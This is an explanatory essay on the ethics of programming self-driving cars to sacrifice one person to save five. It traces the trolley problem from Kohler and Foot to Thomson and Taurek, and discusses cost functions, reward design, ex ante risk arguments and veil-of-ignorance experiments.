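# Should self-driving cars be trained to save five people over one, and who should decide?

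## The five-or-one choice and how a car comes to face it

In a self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, software does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions, with no human standing by to take over. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, had covered 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Over enough miles, some car will face an unavoidable-harm case, in which it cannot stop in time and every manoeuvre open to it will probably injure or kill someone. People disagree about how often such cases occur and, more sharply, about what the software should do in them.

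In the simplest example, an empty car is on its way to collect a passenger. It rounds a bend, and five people are standing in its lane, too close for it to stop in time. The car can swerve right, but one person is standing there. That person is uninvolved, meaning they did nothing to create the danger and will be safe unless the car turns. The car will brake either way, but it will hit the five if it stays in its lane and the one if it swerves. Under the greater-number rule, the car takes whichever option will probably kill or injure the fewest people, so it swerves. Kirchmair (2023) uses almost the same example to work through the law in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*.

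Human drivers have faced this situation for as long as there have been cars, and nobody wrote a rule for them. A driver has only a fraction of a second, so the reaction is closer to a reflex than a decision. With self-driving software, people shape the car's behaviour long beforehand, and for every copy of the car at once. Kirchmair, a legal scholar in Munich, describes this as deciding about life and death "in cold blood", and thinks traffic law has never had to deal with anything like it.

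### Where the case comes from

The story is much older than the technology, and its authors had other things on their minds.

In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a motorist who can still steer but can no longer stop within a short distance. There are people straight ahead, to the left and to the right, and none of them can get away. The driver turns and kills A, but if the car had gone straight, B or C would have died. Kohler asked whether the state may punish the driver and answered "Certainly not". In his example one person dies in place of another, not in place of five, and his subject was the limits of punishment.

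In 1951 Hans Welzel, another German criminal lawyer, published a case in which the choice is between more deaths and fewer. A freight car breaks loose on a steep mountain track and speeds towards a station where a passenger train is standing. A railway official sees that it will kill a great many people and at the last minute diverts it onto the only siding, where it kills three workers who are unloading, as the official knew it would. Welzel, too, was asking about blame, and he concluded that the official was not culpable.

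That verdict is narrower than it looks. Wörner explains in *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("The Switchman 4.0") that most German lawyers today consider throwing the points unlawful, though they may still excuse the official because he faced a tragic situation with no way out. Wörner compares him with the programmer of a self-driving car, since each determines who gets hit, one with a lever and the other with code. But this kind of excuse is for a person in an emergency, and the programmer is not in one while writing the code, so on Wörner's account the programmer cannot plead the emergency afterwards. Kirchmair makes the related point that Kohler and Welzel, in the two old cases, looked back at one person's act and asked whether to punish it, whereas a rule for cars has to be right in advance, when nobody knows who will be standing where. Deciding not to punish a person for an act therefore does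 not by itself show that we should build machines that do the same.

The English-language version of the choice began in a paper about abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). Philippa Foot, an Oxford philosopher, was examining a Catholic doctrine that one may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that one may not aim at. She compared two cases. In one, rioters hold five hostages, and a judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can steer only from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. Most of us say at once that the driver should steer towards the one man, but are appalled at the judge. Foot asked why we respond differently when both exchange one life for five.

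Foot had once thought the doctrine of double effect was the answer, but in the paper she gave a different one. She argued that we owe people negative duties, such as not injuring them, and positive duties, such as bringing them aid, and that the negative ones are generally stricter. The tram driver will injure somebody on either track, so two negative duties conflict, and the only rational course is to do the least injury. The judge would have to injure someone in order to bring aid, which is much harder to justify. Foot took the verdict on the tram for granted and used it to test principles, though people now quote it as a finding.

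Judith Jarvis Thomson, a philosopher at MIT, named the problem in a 1976 paper that also introduced a footbridge version, according to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020). In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) challenged Foot's answer with a case in which the driver has fainted and a bystander can switch the trolley onto the side track. The bystander would kill one person by throwing the switch, whereas doing nothing would let five die without his killing anyone. Foot's principle implies that he should not throw the switch, but Thomson thought he may.

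Thomson's question, then, was why the bystander may turn the trolley when a surgeon may not cut up a healthy young man to give his organs to five dying patients. Nor may someone on a footbridge shove a fat man onto the track so that his body stops the trolley. Her answer in 1985 had two parts. The bystander takes something that already threatens five people and makes it threaten one, and the means of doing so, turning a trolley, violate nobody's rights in themselves. The surgeon creates a new threat. The person on the footbridge does redirect the old one, but by toppling a man off a bridge, which wrongs him whether or not the trolley then hits him. Thomson also suspected that the bystander does the one workman a wrong, though a permissible one, and that nobody is obliged to throw the switch. (She revised her view of the problem in a 2008 paper, which Kamm (2024) discusses.)

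What the empty car should do depends largely on whether it is more like the tram driver or the bystander. Its own motion threatens the five, which puts it in the driver's position, and on Foot's reasoning it should do the least injury. But Thomson noted that a driver who stays on course kills five people by "just sitting there, doing nothing", and she admitted that it is not easy to say what makes this a killing. It is even harder to say when the driver is a program written by people miles away and the car was driving faultlessly until five people stepped out.

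Foot also remarked in passing that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on. She set this uncertainty aside because it got in the way of the philosophy, but engineers would recognise it, because driving software deals almost entirely with uncertain outcomes.

### How the software picks a path

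The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) lists the steps as perception, classification, prediction and path planning. In rough outline, a car in the five-or-one case first uses cameras and other sensors to register shapes in the road. The software classifies the shapes as pedestrians and estimates where each will be over the next few seconds. A part of the software called the trajectory planner then compares possible paths many times a second. It scores each path with a formula called the cost function and picks the path with the lowest score. The formula may include penalties for leaving the lane, braking harshly and being late, and a far larger penalty for the risk of hitting someone. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would probably do.

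Even the car's count of five people is an estimate. The Journal notes that these systems can struggle to distinguish people from shop mannequins, humanoid delivery robots or street advertisements that show people.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the formula. Suppose that under full braking the straight path carries a 60 per cent chance of hitting each of the five, the swerve carries a 90 per cent chance of hitting the one, and each person hit counts as one unit of harm. If the planner adds up the risk to everybody, it scores the straight path at 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 and the swerve at 0.9, and the car swerves. If it looks only at the person in the greatest danger, it scores the straight path at 0.6 and the swerve at 0.9, and the car stays in its lane. If it adds up the risks but also charges 3 units for leaving the lane, the swerve costs 3.9 and the car again stays. The sensor readings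 are identical each time. (Real planners use more elaborate formulas.)

Some companies combine these steps. Axios reports that Waymo started with many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green, and has gradually moved towards fewer, larger ones. The British firm Wayve went further and built its system around end-to-end learning, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving commands. Tesla announced a switch to a similar approach in 2023, according to Fortune (2025). Such a system may have no separate planner and no written formula for anyone to inspect.

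### How a preference for numbers could get in

Engineers can write a preference for saving the five into the cost function, as in the arithmetic above. This is the most visible route, because someone has to type in the term and others can read it. Leaving the term out can still favor the one person over the five. If the formula registers only whether a path hits anybody, five people and one person score the same, and a small penalty, probably for leaving the lane, makes the car hit the five without anyone having decided that it should.

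Training by reward is less direct. A learning system tries actions, receives a score for each, and comes to favour those that score well. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system for crashes that braking alone cannot prevent. The system can hold course, swerve left or swerve right. One reward term falls in proportion to the number of people an action injures. In the five-or-one case, the penalty for holding course is five times the penalty for swerving, so a system trained with this term would learn to swerve. An alternative term gives −100 for any swerve that hits someone and zero for holding course, however many people are in the way, so a system trained with it would learn to drive into the five.

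Mbrice and colleagues call the −100 rule Kantian because, they say, swerving into a pedestrian uses that person as a means, but this is doubtful. Thomson considered a test on which an agent uses the one to save the five only if the rescue would have failed had the one not been there. By that test the surgeon uses the young man, since without him there are no organs, but the swerving car doesn't use the pedestrian, since the five would still be saved if the verge were empty. A rule against swerving into people is therefore different from a rule against using them, though there are other objections to hitting the person at the roadside.

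Mbrice and colleagues also derived a reward from human judgments instead of a formula. They showed people pairs of outcomes, asked which was more ethically appropriate, and trained a model to predict the answers, then used its predictions as the reward. With this method, whether the system prefers to save more people depends on the raters, who in this experiment were two people from a college population.

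The remaining route is for the car to imitate human drivers. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, published a post on the company's methods. Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) summarised the approach as replacing the rules of countless engineers with one network. In a passage quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy wrote, "Self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems." His examples were whether to steer round a puddle and whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He argued that a network trained on human driving learns what humans value.

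For choices like those, the claim is plausible, because people make them all day and the recordings contain many examples. Hardly anyone has ever chosen between hitting five pedestrians and hitting one, and those who did had no time to think. A network must therefore extrapolate mostly from ordinary driving, and the few real examples would teach it human reflexes, which may have little to do with what the same people would endorse on reflection. The network will still produce some action in such a case, but nobody, including its makers, can look up what that action will be.

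### Three conflicts and two questions

The five-or-one case involves two conflicts. The first is between five people outside the car and one other person outside it, and the second is between staying on course and swerving. Small changes to the story separate them. If the car is skidding towards a barrier and must go left, where there are five people, or right, where there is one, it has to turn either way and only the numbers differ. If one person is in the lane and one is at the side, the numbers are equal, and the only question is whether the car may turn towards somebody who was safe. A reader can want the car to spare the five at the barrier and still refuse to let it leave its lane to save five people in its path. If the five are at the side and the one is in the lane, the car should go straight under both the greater-number rule and a rule of staying on course, so the case cannot show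 which rule someone holds.

The car in this example is empty to leave out the conflict between passengers and people outside. If it carried a passenger, and the person at the roadside were replaced by a concrete wall, saving the five would probably kill the passenger. The choice would still be between five people and one, but the passenger paid for the ride, chose to get in, and might not have done so if the company had explained the rule. None of this is true of the person at the roadside, so an answer to one version doesn't automatically apply to the other.

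What the car should do and who should decide are separate questions. Someone may be sure that the car should swerve but object to a manufacturer deciding this in private, or have no view on the five and the one but insist that a parliament vote on it. The usual candidates for making the decision are manufacturers, owners, governments and the public. The car itself is not among them. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* calls it absurd to say the vehicle has a moral duty not to kill, but quite reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

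## The case for saving the greater number

Defenders of the greater-number rule draw on three arguments. The simplest is that five deaths are worse than one because more lives are lost. The second relies on Foot's verdict on the tram driver. The third is that each of us has reason to want the rule before any crash happens, which may appeal even to people who think nobody should add lives together. Each argument, if it fails, would fail for a different reason, so a reader can reject one and keep the others.

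### Counting lives

Everyone in the road matters equally. If each death is an equal loss, five deaths are a greater loss than one, and a car that cannot avoid both should avoid the greater loss. The skidding car has to steer into either the five or the one, and it is hard to think of a reason for it to hit the five.

Many people who work on the technology reason this way. In interviews for *All things equal*, 17 experts on autonomous vehicles explained their answers to trolley problems by the number of lives at stake. Some named utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everybody taken together, while others simply said that a car should save more lives. One expert started from 1,000 people against one, where the answer seemed obvious, and then could find no "very strong rational reason" to answer differently at two against one. Some also thought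 that hitting a single person would be easier to program and more predictable, because it is hard to program a car to predict how a group will move. This practical reason has nothing to do with the value of lives, and it would presumably favor hitting the five if they were standing still and the one was running.

The public seems to favor saving the greater number, at least in a rescue. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in neonatal intensive care, included a question about whether to send a lifeboat to five people or to one, and the overwhelming majority chose the five. Some egalitarian philosophers would instead toss a coin to give all six people the same chance, though they admit that this is counterintuitive. Their argument is roughly that each of the five stands to lose one life, just as the one does, so nobody faces a loss five times as bad.

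A standard reply to those who favor tossing a coin does not depend on adding up losses. Suppose the skidding car has one person on each side, so tossing a coin is fair. Now four more people walk up on the left. If the car still tosses a coin, it does what it would have done without them, and each of the four can individually complain that their life made no difference to the decision. Tossing a coin also kills three people on average, while always sparing the five kills one.

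Still, the coin has supporters outside philosophy. Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) ran three experiments on crashes in which a car can save one life or many, and found robust support for a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians equal, 50:50 chances of survival. The preference held up when they reworded the cases and when they added other rules based on chance. Their cases set passengers against people outside, so some of the support may come from reluctance to have a car sacrifice its own passenger. It's weaker evidence about five pedestrians and one. (In surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, participants approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, though they preferred not to ride in them.)

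A more serious difficulty is that the lifeboat and the barrier are both easy cases. The sea kills the person the lifeboat leaves behind, and the skidding car has to turn one way or the other. In the original example, though, the person at the roadside is safe until the car turns. Five deaths are also worse than one in the surgeon's case, yet hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may cut up the young man. So we can count lives to learn which outcome is worse, but a defender of the swerve must also give some reason to think that causing the better outcome doesn't wrong the person who dies.

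### Is the car maker a driver or a bystander?

Foot's treatment of the tram driver offers such a reason. If the car is like the tram, whoever is responsible for it will break the duty not to injure people whichever way it goes, either five times or once. On this view, swerving is the less bad of two ways of doing the same wrong, rather than a rescue that kills someone. The surgeon has no such excuse, because he will injure nobody if he does nothing.

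Whether the comparison holds matters a good deal, because the bystander's permission to act is much less secure than the driver's. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, credit Thomson's 2008 paper with a version in which the bystander has a third option, turning the trolley on himself. This version raises the question of whether someone who would not make that sacrifice may impose it on another person. If the car's maker is only a bystander, the same doubt applies to the greater-number rule.

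A self-driving car has no duties, but its programmer does, and the programmer writes the code months before the crash. In one respect, this makes the programmer more like the trolley's driver than the bystander at the switch. If the bystander does nothing, the trolley does what it would have done had he never been born. The programmer doesn't have that option, because even keeping the car in its lane requires code that someone has to write.

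The driver and the bystander both face six particular people, whereas the programmer is deciding in advance how thousands of cars will behave, without knowing who will be affected. This is closer to writing the tram company's rulebook, and it's doubtful that intuitions about what one person should do at a switch help much in choosing rules.

The manufacturer is probably the best candidate for having the driver's duties. It put the vehicle on the road and earns money from it. If the car hits five people, people will say that the company's car killed them, but they wouldn't say that a bystander who left the switch alone had killed anyone. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by the German transport minister, held that accountability moves from the motorist to manufacturers and operators, and to the bodies that decide infrastructure, policy and law.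 Being accountable afterwards isn't quite the same as having the driver's duties at the time, but if the manufacturer and the operator don't have those duties, it is hard to see who does.

Whoever puts self-driving cars on the road contributes to the danger when five people step out in front of one, even if the car was driving faultlessly and the five contributed more. This partly answers the objection that the danger is not the maker's doing. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue that no driver is ever "absolutely without fault" when the vehicle hits somebody, because careful driving only limits the risk to others and the driver knowingly took the remaining risk. They were writing about blame and luck, and about the users of cars, and they concluded that users should share the cost of accidents, not that each user is culpable. But their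 reasoning about risk also applies to whoever puts the cars on the road.

How much the maker contributed to the danger matters, though. Suppose the brakes have failed. The maker's defective product now threatens all six people, none of whom helped cause the danger, and the maker is in almost exactly the position of Foot's driver. If instead the five have run out against a red light, the maker has contributed only the ordinary risk of traffic. Its duty to them may then be weaker than its duty to the person at the roadside, who did nothing to cause the danger. Foot's workmen, by contrast, were all on the track for the same reason. The argument that the car should break "the same duty" fewer times assumes that the duty is equally strict towards everyone, which is harder to assume when some of the pedestrians were careless.

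In other cases, the maker really is a bystander. Suppose a runaway lorry is heading for five people, and an empty self-driving car parked nearby could shunt it towards one. The car threatens nobody unless it moves. If the greater-number rule covers every manoeuvre open to the car, it requires the car to shunt the lorry, but Foot's argument does not justify doing so. Her reasoning supports a narrower rule, that a car should kill as few as possible of the people it is already about to kill. Car makers may not need a broader rule, since cases like the lorry will be rare.

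### Which rule to want beforehand

If programmers are writing a rulebook, it seems natural to judge the rule ex ante, before anyone knows who will be in which position. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, two philosophers in Munich, used this approach to answer a worry about self-driving cars in general. The philosopher Patrick Lin had pointed out that if such cars halved the 32,000 deaths a year on American roads, the 16,000 saved would be a net figure. The cars might save 20,000 people and kill 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Lin was troubled that this looked like a trade in lives.

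Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that a liberal state may not violate one person's basic rights to benefit others, however large the benefit. But they argue that nobody is being sacrificed for others, because whether a decision is in your interest depends on the odds at the time, not on how things turn out. If flying from Egypt to South Africa is safer than taking the boat, flying is in a traveller's interest, even if the plane crashes and a colleague who took the boat has a pleasant trip. Likewise, a glued-in windscreen may delay rescuers while somebody bleeds to death, but having one was still in that person's interest.

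Their argument was for allowing the cars at all, and it doesn't mention swerving. *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* ("Self-Driving Cars and Trolley Problems"; Hevelke, 2016) considers software that weighs potential victims against one another to minimise the number and severity of injuries. The main issues it discusses include higher risk for certain groups, bad incentives and fairness. Others have applied the reasoning to policy. The German commission, to which Nida-Rümelin spoke, allowed that general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable, and Kirchmair argues for something similar based on the state's legal duty to protect life.

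Invented figures make the argument for swerving easier to follow. Suppose a country of 60 million people has 1,000 crashes a year in which a car must kill either five people or one. That is surely far too many, but the argument depends only on the ratio of deaths. If cars stay on course, 5,000 people die, and the average person's yearly risk is 5,000 ÷ 60 million, or about 8.3 in 100,000. If cars swerve, 1,000 die and the risk is about 1.7 in 100,000. Provided that everyone is equally likely to be in any of the six positions, the rule cuts each person's risk by four fifths. Someone later killed by a swerving car had as much reason as anyone else to want the rule beforehand, because she only had to compare two risks to herself, not weigh her life against five others.

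The figures assume 1,000 crashes a year whichever rule the cars follow. One possible worry about incentives is that people walking in groups might take less care if they knew that cars would swerve for them. But crashes would have to increase fivefold, to 5,000 a year, before swerving cars killed as many people as cars that stay on course.

A harder objection is that the same reasoning seems to justify killing people for their organs. Suppose hospitals killed one healthy person, picked by lot, whenever the organs would save five. If everybody were equally likely to need an organ, this would also lower everybody's risk of death, but most of us would still be appalled. So lowering everybody's risk can't be enough to justify a policy. The defender has to explain why cars differ from hospitals, and the obvious explanation is Foot's, that the car already threatens somebody and the surgeon does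 not. The ex ante argument therefore probably depends on a further argument like Foot's, although people often present it as sufficient by itself.

### When some people are usually the one

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument holds only if there is no identifiable group whose risk goes up, and they say that such a group could be a major ethical problem. The invented country met this condition because everyone was equally exposed. On real roads, people differ in where, when and with whom they walk, so the condition may not hold.

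Suppose that 6 million of the 60 million people usually walk alone. One of them is the person at the roadside in half of the 1,000 crashes, but they make up only 2 per cent of the 5,000 people in the groups of five. If cars stay on course, 100 of them die each year, a risk of about 1.7 in 100,000. If cars swerve, 500 die, a risk of about 8.3 in 100,000. Swerving therefore makes their risk five times as high, although it was supposed to cut everybody's risk by four fifths. The table also includes the coin toss described earlier, in which a car swerves half the time.

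| What the cars do | Deaths a year | Yearly risk to the 6 million who walk alone (per 100,000) | Yearly risk to the other 54 million (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 5,000 | 1.7 | 9.1 |
| Swerve | 1,000 | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Toss a coin | 3,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A lone walker who considers only her own risk should want cars to stay on course. The argument that the swerve was in his interest all along applies to the man with the windscreen, but not to her. Swerving less often doesn't solve the problem, because any amount of swerving raises her risk above 1.7.

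Defenders may answer that she should compare her risk with what it was before self-driving cars. Suppose her risk of dying on the roads was 15 in 100,000 when people drove, and self-driving cars prevent every fatal crash except the unavoidable ones. Her risk then falls to 8.3 in 100,000, even if the cars swerve. This satisfies Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition as they state it, since they asked whether introducing the cars raises anyone's risk. But she can reply that the same cars would lower her risk to 1.7 if they didn't swerve. She benefits from replacing human drivers under either rule, so it seems odd to count that benefit as compensation for the swerving, unless for some reason the country can't have one without the other.

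Compensation is more promising, because the people who gain from swerving gain far more than the lone walkers lose. Swerving costs 400 additional lives a year among the 6 million and saves 4,400 among the 54 million. Suppose everyone would accept €50 a year for an additional 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and would pay the same to remove such a risk. Each lone walker would then need about €333 a year. That comes to €2 billion in total, or about €37 from each of the others, who each value their reduction in risk at about €407. Everyone would be better off by their own valuation. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest a tax or compulsory insurance for users of self-driving cars, perhaps depending partly on mileage, which could raise the money. But their scheme pays for accidents after they happen. To restore the ex ante argument, somebody would have to identify all 6 million lone walkers and pay them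 in advance, including the great majority whom no car will ever hit. Some people would also refuse the extra risk at any price.

A defender could also point out that most people move between the groups. Somebody may walk alone at 25, with a pushchair and two other parents at 35, and alone again at 80. Exposure is therefore likely to be more even over a lifetime than in any one year. This argument applies to some of the 6 million, but not to those who live and walk alone for decades, who may already be badly off in other ways.

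Finally, one might give up the claim that everybody benefits and compare policies by the risk to the worst-placed group. Swerving is still slightly better than staying on course, since the worst-placed group has a risk of 8.3 if cars swerve and 9.1 if they stay. But the coin is better than both on this standard, with a risk of 5.0 for everybody. It also kills 2,000 more people a year than swerving. Anyone who thinks equality can't justify those extra deaths is adding up lives again, and has gone back to the direct argument.

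All of this depends on how unequal the exposure would really be, and we can't settle that with invented figures. Walking alone is also only one way of being unusually exposed. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) draws attention to people who will still travel in human-driven cars while others ride in self-driving ones. It considers the effects on them alongside the greater safety that everyone might have in the long run if self-driving cars minimised harm instead of always protecting their occupants. In this example, the conflict is between passengers and people outside, and the group at risk is much easier to identify than people who walk alone.

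### Choosing without knowing who you are

The ex ante argument resembles a well-known one in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. Rawls thought they should make the worst position as good as possible, a rule called maximin. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and pick whatever was best on average. In a crash involving five people and one, Harsanyi's method favors swerving, because you have a five-in-six chance of dying if the car stays on course and a one-in-six chance if it swerves. Maximin doesn't favor either choice, because the worst position is death both ways.

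In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants to test how this kind of reasoning affects people's judgments. Participants in the veil condition first said what they would want the decision-maker to do in a dilemma if they did not know which of the people affected they would be. The researchers then tested whether this exercise affected their later choices.

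The self-driving car case involved one passenger and nine pedestrians. Behind the veil, a participant was equally likely to be any of the ten, and so had a 10 per cent chance of dying if the car sacrificed its passenger and a 90 per cent chance if it protected the passenger. Participants who had gone through this exercise were more likely to favour a law requiring self-driving cars to save the greater number. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern for a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a real donation to charity. They report that the results are not explained by anchoring (being pulled towards one's earlier answer), reasoning about probabilities, or simply taking other people's perspectives.

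Martin, Kusev and colleagues objected, as Bruno and colleagues recount, that the uneven odds invite selfishness, since people with nine chances in ten of being a pedestrian will naturally vote for the pedestrians. This is true, but it isn't a design flaw. Anyone with an equal chance of being each of ten people has nine chances in ten of being one of the nine, and the ex ante argument appeals to exactly this kind of self-interest. The objection also applies less to the second stage, which came after the exercise. When Martin, Kusev and colleagues ran their own version with even odds, people who could see every perspective still supported saving the greater number more than people who saw only the passenger's.

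In a later essay, *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman take the findings as further support for consequentialist approaches to ethics, which judge acts by their outcomes. That seems too strong. The experiments show that people are more likely to favour saving the greater number when they set aside who they are, but the two sides disagree about whether one ought to set that aside when the person at the roadside is about to die so that others can live. The car case also set a passenger against people outside, so it doesn't directly test whether a car may turn towards an uninvolved pedestrian.

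The results also depend on which options people are offered. Bruno and colleagues gave 239 Italian participants a crash with one passenger and three pedestrians, and offered three options, each stated as chances of survival. The option that saved the most people gave the passenger a 1 per cent chance and each pedestrian 99 per cent. A second option protected the passenger and one pedestrian at the expense of the other two. The third spread the danger, giving the passenger 42 per cent, two pedestrians 38 per cent each and the other pedestrian 90 per cent. On average, 3.0 people survive under the first option and 2.1 under the third, a difference of nearly one life.

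A large minority still chose to spread the danger. When participants saw only the percentages, 64 per cent chose the option that saved the most people and 33 per cent chose the one that spread the danger. When the columns were labelled "passenger" and "pedestrian", but participants weren't told which they would be, the figures were 52 and 42 per cent. Bruno and colleagues had predicted the opposite shift. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, participants who chose principles for AI systems from behind a veil also leaned towards helping the worst-off. So people behind a veil don't reliably maximise the total. Huang and colleagues didn't give their participants the option of spreading the risk.

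Bruno and colleagues then told participants who they were in the scenario. Of those who learned they were the passenger, 28 per cent still wanted the car to save the most people, compared with 72 per cent of those who learned they were one of the pedestrians at risk.

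## The case against trading one life for five

People reject the greater-number rule for different reasons. The most radical deny that five deaths are worse than one. Others accept that five deaths are worse but think the car should not swerve into someone who was safe. Still others care how people came to be in danger, and would protect one person on the pavement before five who had run into the road. Each view would require training the car differently.

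### Whether deaths add up

Taurek (1977) takes the radical view in *Should the Numbers Count?*, using a case borrowed from Foot. You own a supply of a drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek thought you may save David, whereas most people think you should save the five unless there is some special reason not to. If Taurek cared about all six equally, he would toss a coin, even with fifty people on the other side instead of five.

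His argument starts from what David may do. If David owned the drug, he could keep it and live without violating anyone's rights. Taurek imagined David being told that five deaths would be far worse than his own, and asking, "Worse for whom?" They would be worse for each of the five, but not for David, and Taurek could find no satisfactory meaning for "worse" that left out whom it was worse for. He argued that if David may put his own life first, anyone else who owns the drug and cares more about David than about the five may also put David's life first.

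Taurek's argument rests on the view that different people's losses do not add up. He would save five equally valuable objects from a fire rather than a sixth, because five are worth more to him. But he cared about people because each of them minds what happens to them, and each of the five loses no more if the other four die too. In the same way, he thought, many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine.

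In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replied to each of these steps. He argued that David may keep the drug because his own life is at stake, but that this permission doesn't extend to strangers. If it did, you might be permitted to save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life, since the arm's owner would perhaps be allowed to make that choice. Taurek accepted this consequence, but few other people would.

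Parfit pointed out that somebody who has fifty headaches suffers more than somebody who has one, although she never feels all fifty at once. Suffering can therefore add up without anyone feeling the total, and it is hard to see why it should stop adding up when different people have the headaches. He also rejected the charge that saving the larger group treats people unequally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

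Parfit granted that there is something to be said for tossing a coin to decide whom to help, because it gives everybody a chance. But tossing a coin between saving one person's arm and another person's life would also give both a chance, and that reason seems too weak to justify the toss. Parfit thought it was also too weak when the choice is between one life and five.

The argument about four more people joining the skidding car's left-hand victim comes from Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, sets out their reasoning with three patients. Alan and Bob both need your medicine and you can save only one, so you may save either. If you can save Christine along with Bob, her claim must, in Scanlon's words, "at least have the power to break this tie".

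Doggett doesn't think this refutes Taurek. Suppose Alan is on one island and Bob and Christine are on another. On Taurek's view, Christine's presence doesn't settle where you sail, but it does mean that if you go to Bob's island, you must take her aboard too. So she makes the same kind of difference as Alan and Bob. Kamm and Scanlon need her presence to decide where you sail, and Doggett argues that insisting on this is simply endorsing their conclusion.

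Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, explains the stalemate by comparing the two views to voting rules. Parfit's view resembles majority rule, and Taurek's resembles unanimity, under which any single voter can block the rest. Both rules treat voters as equals, in the sense that it never matters who holds which opinion. But one additional vote breaks a tie only under majority rule. If Muñoz is right, we can't settle whether to count lives by appealing to equality. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later remark that his treatment of this problem seemed to him the least satisfactory part of his book.

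Taurek's position is therefore harder to refute than it first looks, but that isn't much of a reason to adopt it. For most of us, the belief that five deaths are worse than one is firmer than any of the premises he used against it.

It is also unclear how much Taurek would object to a rule that cars should save the greater number, because he was writing about whom to rescue, not whom to hit. The five strangers have no claim on your drug, and he relied on this when he said that you don't wrong them by keeping it. Pedestrians do have a claim not to be run over, so each of the five could complain about a car that hit them. Taurek could still deny that five such wrongs are worse than one, but he could not say that the car wronged none of them.

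Taurek's last example is closer to traffic. A volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a handful in the south, and the captain of the only coastguard ship must choose where to go first. Taurek accepted that the captain may have a duty to sail north, because the ship belongs to all the islanders and they could have agreed in advance to save as many people as possible. If nobody knows where they will be, this policy gives each of them the best chance of being saved. This is the ex ante argument for swerving, which Taurek did not dispute.

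He also saw that this reasoning fails when people face unequal risks. If most people always live in the north, a southerner gets less from the policy than a northerner who has paid the same for the ship. Taurek thought the southerners might demand equal chances, a lower premium or some other compensation. People who usually walk alone could make the same demands in a country where cars swerve to save the larger group. But if the risks were evenly spread, even Taurek, the best-known opponent of counting lives, would have no objection in principle to a public rule that saves the most people.

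### Turning the car on someone who was safe

Somebody who agrees with Parfit about the drug can still think the car should stay in its lane, because swerving kills a person who was in no danger, whereas David dies of his illness if the five get the drug.

We seem to restrict harm of this kind even when it would save lives. In a case from Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, a trolley is taking an injured passenger to hospital, and an innocent person is trapped on the track ahead. The driver clearly has to stop, even though the passenger will then die. The answer seems to be the same if the trolley is carrying five injured passengers, so saving more people can't be enough to justify running somebody over. But the trolley driver can avoid killing anyone by stopping, an option the car in the five-or-one case doesn't have.

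Thomson sided with opponents of the swerve in 2008, when she published "Turning the Trolley" and rejected her 1985 view that a bystander may turn the trolley away from five people and onto one workman. She relied on a version of the case in which the bystander can also turn the trolley on himself. Morality doesn't require him to die for the five. But Thomson argued that if he is unwilling to sacrifice his own life to save them, he may not sacrifice the workman's, so he must let the five die.

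She then took away the third option. Most of us would not have chosen it, and she thought that a bystander like us still can't "decently regard himself as entitled" to sacrifice somebody else. In her view, even a rare bystander who would have been willing to die may not turn the trolley, because the workman has not agreed to die. If she was right, the trolley problem becomes a "nonproblem", as Oxford University Press summarises her conclusion, because we may neither turn the trolley nor push a man off a footbridge, and there is no difference between the two cases to explain.

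Few replies have supported this argument. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, objects that what I would be willing to suffer is evidence about my character, not about what I may do. A president who dodged the draft may lack the standing to draft others, but whether the country may have a draft depends on the reasons for and against it. And even if I were too selfish to accept a blackened toenail to save five lives, I ought to blacken someone else's to save them. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also concludes that Thomson was wrong to change her mind.

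Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, adds cases in which we may impose a burden that we would not volunteer to bear. She thinks you may put a shield around the five even if you know that the trolley will bounce off it and kill somebody else, and even if you would not use the shield if the trolley were going to bounce towards you. She also mentions the military draft, where the citizens who set it up all expose themselves to the risk of being called up, although none of them has to volunteer.

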